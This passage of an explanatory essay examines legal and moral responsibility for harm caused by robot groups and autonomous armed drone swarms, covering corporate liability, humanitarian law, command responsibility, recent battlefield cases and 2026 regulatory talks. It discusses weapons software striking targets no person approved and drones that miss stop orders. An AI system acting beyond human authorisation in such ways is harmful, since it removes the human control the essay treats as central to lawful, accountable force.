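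The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 changed this in the United Kingdom. A court can now convict an organisation if a gross failure in how it managed or organised its activities caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. This suits robot groups well because a prosecutor could point to untested updates and overloaded supervisors without proving which employee should have noticed the fatal combination. But the offence applies only when someone has died.

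According to *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, the legal scholar Thomas Weigend would instead extend corporate criminal liability to harm that robots cause only if a human acting for the company was at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling them. This protects careful companies from punishment for bad luck. However, prosecutors could face the same problem as in the ferry trial if they have to find one negligent person among many who each made a small mistake.

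Regulatory offences avoid much of this difficulty because they punish a company for breaking a specific safety duty, whether or not anyone gets hurt. A law could make it a crime to run robots from several makers together without first testing them together, or to assign a supervisor more robots than the company has shown one person can handle. The prosecutor would need the test records and the staff schedule, but would not have to reconstruct a collision.

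The penalty must be large enough to deter violations. If a joint test costs 60,000 euros and inspectors catch one violation in ten, skipping the test is cheaper on average when the fine is below 600,000 euros.

Some regulatory offences don't require proof of fault, which can be unfair to individuals. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's president for illegal shipments under a law that did not require proof that he knew about them. Turner quotes Justice Felix Frankfurter, who defended such laws because they place the hardship on people who could at least have informed themselves rather than on "the innocent public who are totally helpless". That argument is stronger for fining a company than for imprisoning a person.

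*Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* warns against expecting too much of criminal law, and favours strict licensing and compensation over punishing people merely for developing or selling robots that learn. Making it an offence to break specific safety duties is compatible with that view, because a company could still sell such robots if it had tested them properly. If Arizona had required companies to assess the risks before reducing safety staff, it could have charged Uber when the company removed the second person from its test cars, about five months before Herzberg's death.

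## What changes when the robots carry weapons?

Unlike robots in warehouses and on roads, which hurt people only when something goes wrong, an armed drone hurts people when it works as intended. An injury alone therefore doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Whether an attack was lawful depends largely on who or what it was aimed at, what the people behind it knew, and whether they could still have called it off.

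Armed forces and journalists often use "swarm" for any large group of coordinated drones, including groups with a central coordinator. The legal problems are similar with or without a central coordinator, because software makes decisions that soldiers used to make.

### Approving a mission and approving a strike

Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones to destroy enemy artillery. The commander and the coordinator might divide the decisions like this:

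| | Commander, before launch | Coordinator, during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Area | A zone of 6 by 5 kilometres | Which drone searches which part |
| Duration | 40 minutes | When each drone attacks |
| Target | Artillery vehicles | Which objects match, and which drone strikes each one |
| Force | 20 drones with two sizes of warhead | How many drones to use on one target |

If the commander must approve each strike as well as the mission, a drone that finds a vehicle beside a barn sends back an image, and a person decides whether the vehicle is a gun or a tractor. If the commander approves only the mission, nobody looks at the vehicle before the drone hits it. The person who activates such a system may not know what it will strike, when, or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains.

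By approving the mission, the commander accepts the software's error rate for every strike in it. If the software is wrong about 2% of its targets and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 strikes hits the wrong object is

1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33

or 33%. A commander who would accept a 2% risk for one important strike might not accept a risk of one in three for the mission.

It can also be hard to say which machine is the autonomous weapon. Each drone might fly to the coordinates it receives, as a guided missile does, while the coordinator chooses those coordinates. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and times strikes should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would suit robot groups, because tests of a single drone can't show how the coordinator chooses among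 many possible targets.

### Three duties in every attack

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how armed forces may fight. Three of its duties are especially important here:

- **Distinction:** attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and may aim only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objects.
- **Proportionality:** they must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
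- **Precaution:** they must do what is feasible to verify targets and spare civilians, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would break either of the other rules.

These duties bind people, but no treaty expressly requires a person to approve every strike. Whoever plans an attack still needs enough information to judge it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that distinguishing a fighter from a civilian often means reading someone's intentions from their voice, face or body language. It also argues that nobody can program a machine in advance for every situation in which a commander must judge proportionality.

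In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Miller (2025) makes the related point that software can't apply a moral principle, only a measurable substitute. An example is a rule to fire at armed figures in light-blue uniforms who have nobody close to them. A soldier in that uniform who wants to surrender may still match the description. Because a missile can't surrender, the objection is much weaker for a system that shoots down incoming missiles.

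A group makes all three duties harder to meet, because the facts behind the commander's judgement can change during the mission. For example, the commander might approve a strike on a gun 20 metres from a house, using a drone whose warhead is dangerous within 10 metres. If the enemy shoots that drone down, a coordinator that selects only by travel time would give the task to the nearest remaining drone, whose warhead might be dangerous within 30 metres. The house would then be inside the danger area, and nobody would have judged whether the risk to it is proportionate. The coordinator should therefore treat warhead size as part of the approval.

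A broken link can also cause an unnecessary second strike. One drone destroys the gun, but its report never reaches the others. Five minutes later, when neighbours have come to help the wounded, another drone attacks the wreck. The second strike brings no military advantage that could justify harming them.

Cancelling an attack is even harder. If the gun's crew surrenders, the commander may see this through one drone's camera and order the whole group to stop. At the Orlando drone show, a correction reached only 498 of the 500 drones. If two armed drones missed an order to stop, they could kill people who had surrendered. Approvals that expire after a few minutes unless someone renews them would reduce this risk, but the enemy could then end the mission by jamming the radio signal.

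Lawyers also have to decide what counts as one attack. If the whole mission is a single attack, the commander can weigh the total expected harm once, before launch. If each strike is a separate attack, someone may have to make that judgement for every strike. The first interpretation makes autonomy easier to justify, but it is less convincing for missions that last longer or cover a larger area.

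### What a commander must know and prevent

A commander who deliberately sends armed drones against civilians commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. Command responsibility covers crimes that subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a prosecutor must show that:

1. forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander did not control them properly
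2. the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing it or about to
3. the commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime, punish it or report it for investigation.

A commander is liable for failing to prevent a war crime only if a subordinate commits one. An armed drone cannot, because a war crime requires a guilty state of mind and a machine has none. If the coordinator mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier and sends a drone to destroy it, no subordinate has committed a crime that the commander could have prevented.

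Human Rights Watch adds that the other two steps would be difficult even if a court ignored this problem. The commander may not understand the software well enough to expect a particular error, and may be unable to stop it if the link is down or the drone acts too fast.

Command responsibility still applies to the people who work with the drones. If a supervisor keeps approving strikes on ambulances and the commander knows but does nothing, both can be guilty. Requiring a person to approve each strike therefore makes it easier to apply existing criminal law. But if that person has only three seconds to check each image, the requirement can also create a moral crumple zone, where they take the blame for errors they had little chance to catch.

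### Sparrow's argument

The philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a stronger conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and he considers three candidates for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes:

- The **programmer** may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and can't predict every choice it will make.
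- The **commander** ordered its use. But the more the weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for those choices.
- The **machine** can't be responsible because it can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use the weapon, since none of the three can fairly be blamed for what it does. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an officer to control fully but isn't mature enough to take the blame. Matthias describes a similar responsibility gap, but Sparrow treats it as a reason not to use the weapon at all.

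*Mind the Gap* argues for a ban on legal grounds. Besides the difficulties with criminal law, it finds that victims would have little chance of compensation in American courts. The US military is immune from lawsuits over combat and over acts in foreign countries, and its contractors have similar protection if they follow the government's specifications. A civilian injured by an American armed drone might therefore have nobody to sue, whereas the injured warehouse worker could choose among three suppliers.

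### Four replies

Under the law of armed conflict, a state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do and owes compensation if they break the rules. If its soldiers launch autonomous drones, the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. However, victims usually can't take a foreign state to court themselves, and the state may have broken no rule if a strike was a reasonable mistake. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes a separate system that would hold states accountable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault doesn't punish anyone or show victims that justice has been done.

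Another reply, which Miller makes, is that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows if they use a weapon that they know, or should know, is unpredictable. This answers Sparrow well if a commander sends drones into a town after tests have shown that the drones mistake buses for troop carriers.

If a commander tested the drones thoroughly and chose an empty area, and a drone still killed a civilian, perhaps nobody is to blame. The same is true when a hidden defect sends an ordinary shell off course, and few people think this makes artillery immoral. Sparrow could answer that somebody at least chose the shell's target. The disagreement is therefore about whether a just war requires a human to choose each target, or only to choose the weapon and mission carefully.

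Miller also argues that designers, manufacturers and operators who knew about the danger share responsibility with the commanders, and he rejects the search for one responsible person. This view suits a swarm, whose behaviour depends on many people's work, but a court still has to decide what each person did wrong. A technician who reported a fault to a superior shouldn't be blamed as much as the general who ignored the report.

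A new offence of negligent deployment could make some of these failures criminal. War crimes under the Rome Statute generally require intent and knowledge, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. The new offence would cover a commander who used armed drones without the tests or limits that a reasonable commander would have required, if the drones then killed people unlawfully. The prosecutor wouldn't need to show that a machine had committed a crime.

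The offence would be fair only if commanders had accurate test results for the whole group of robots and the power to refuse the mission. If officials hid bad results, they should face prosecution instead of the commander. The main practical obstacle is that states may be unwilling to prosecute their own officers.

### What armed drones have done so far

A video of a drone hitting a tank looks the same whether a person or a program chose the tank. To verify that the drone acted autonomously, investigators would need logs that show how the target was selected, whether anyone approved it and whether the drone still had a link to its operator. Armed forces rarely publish such records, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how much people were involved in a particular attack.

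The best-known disputed case is from Libya in 2020. Miller, citing coverage of a 2021 UN report, writes that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone found and attacked soldiers without human intervention. The UN experts were less definite. They listed the Kargu-2 among weapons that had pursued retreating forces and said such weapons were programmed to attack without a data link, but they did not document a particular attack in which the autonomous mode was on. The manufacturer, STM, later said that an operator had to approve an attack. Neither the report nor STM's denial establishes what happened.

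The evidence of coordination is better in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) describes software from the company Swarmer that lets a few drones decide among themselves when each will strike. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones. Swarmer says a person still decides whether to attack. If so, the software chose how to carry out a strike that people had approved.

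The size of a drone attack doesn't prove that the drones coordinated with one another either. When Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with 117 drones in June 2025, President Zelensky said a matching number of pilots had flown them. In a 2016 US trial, three fighter jets released 103 small drones that did coordinate with one another, but they were unarmed, as were the robots in the OFFSET exercises.

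*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story published by WFTV, reports activists' claim that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts but are not in widespread use. Public evidence supports the claim that small coordinated groups of robots have fought in combat, but it does not establish that a large armed swarm has chosen human targets by itself.

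### The American rules

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. It dates from 2012, and its last known revision was in 2023. It requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each strike, and approving a mission may be enough. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. When the 2023 version was released, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz said that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

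On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. In late September, the update was still in progress, according to RBC-Ukraine, a news agency summarising a Washington Post story. The memorandum calls for military AI to be "controllable", but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A person on the loop could meet that definition without approving any strike.

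In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls for updating the directive's definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

Other Pentagon documents point towards less direct control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes targeting guidance from April 2026 that sets out an expected shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. The guidance also says the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the reply does not contradict the guidance about a possible future.

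The Pentagon also has trouble following its own AI guidelines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. A commander can't judge an armed swarm's error rate if nobody measures it. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, however, and some were at an early stage.

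*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. In July, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons, one step towards a law. The Pentagon plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, but its support in Congress looks doubtful, according to *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* (Defense Daily).

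### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Existing humanitarian law applies to these weapons, but no treaty deals with them specifically. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block a new rule.

In September 2026, a group of government experts settled on elements of a possible agreement. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that the two countries first had several safeguards removed, including a requirement that a person verify a target chosen by AI before a strike. Wording that required systems to work predictably and reliably was also removed from the draft. RBC-Ukraine adds that the changes took about 15 hours in a closed session. Both outlets rely on the Washington Post, whose account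 came from three anonymous participants. The US, Russia and the UN did not comment.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference followed on 16–20 November and ran into the early hours of the 21st. Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Ukraine, which relies heavily on drones, was among the countries that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol (LB.ua, citing the Guardian).

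The conference instead gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier.

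Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without needing everyone's consent, as countries did for landmines and cluster munitions. But the US, Russia and Israel never joined either of those treaties.

### A ban, human approval and jamming

Human Rights Watch wants a complete ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, because it expects that armies allowed to use them in limited situations would also use them in others. Supporters of cluster munitions argued that armies could use them lawfully against military targets in empty deserts, but even generally responsible armies used them in populated areas. A ban could also stigmatise the weapons in countries that never signed it.

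Opponents of a complete ban argue that some battlefields contain no civilians, and that machines react faster than people and don't kill out of fear or anger. Ships and cities already rely on defences that respond automatically to incoming missiles. The ICRC proposes a narrower ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, with restrictions on the rest. This would still allow missile defence.

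Any of these rules would be hard to verify for armed swarms. A software change could let the same drones attack without waiting for approval, and no inspector could see that change from outside.

Miller would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop but might allow those with a person on the loop under strict conditions. A less predictable weapon is easier to justify if, for example, it doesn't learn during the mission, carries a small payload, flies only a few kilometres and operates where civilians left long ago. The person must also have time to intervene. If 12 drones attack within a minute, a supervisor who needs 30 seconds to check each target can check only two in that time.

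Requiring approval for each strike solves that problem but slows the attack. With the same 12 targets, the last drone waits six minutes for an answer, and a vehicle moving at 30 kilometres per hour could be three kilometres away by then. More supervisors would shorten the wait, but only while the radio link works.

Jamming is the strongest military argument for autonomy. If a drone needs human permission just before it strikes, the enemy can protect a valuable target by blocking the signal. An army that insists on live approval may lose battles to one that doesn't, and its own soldiers and civilians may die as a result.

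But this argument supports some kinds of autonomy much better than others. If a person has already chosen a particular gun as the target, a drone that loses its link can finish the attack without choosing a target itself. The commander can no longer cancel the strike, so the approval should expire soon. If the drone was still searching when the link failed, it would have to choose a target that no person has seen. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 barred drones designed to attack only targets selected by a person from selecting new ones after losing contact.

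An army can also guide drones through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't block, though the cable limits their range and can break. Even with jamming, people can do a lot of damage with drones. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times that describes remote strikes.

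A reasonable rule for groups of armed drones would let those that lose contact with their operators finish recently approved strikes but require them to stop searching for new targets. The army would miss some enemy guns and lose some drones. These drawbacks are easier to justify near a town than over the open sea, where a ship may have only seconds to stop a missile.
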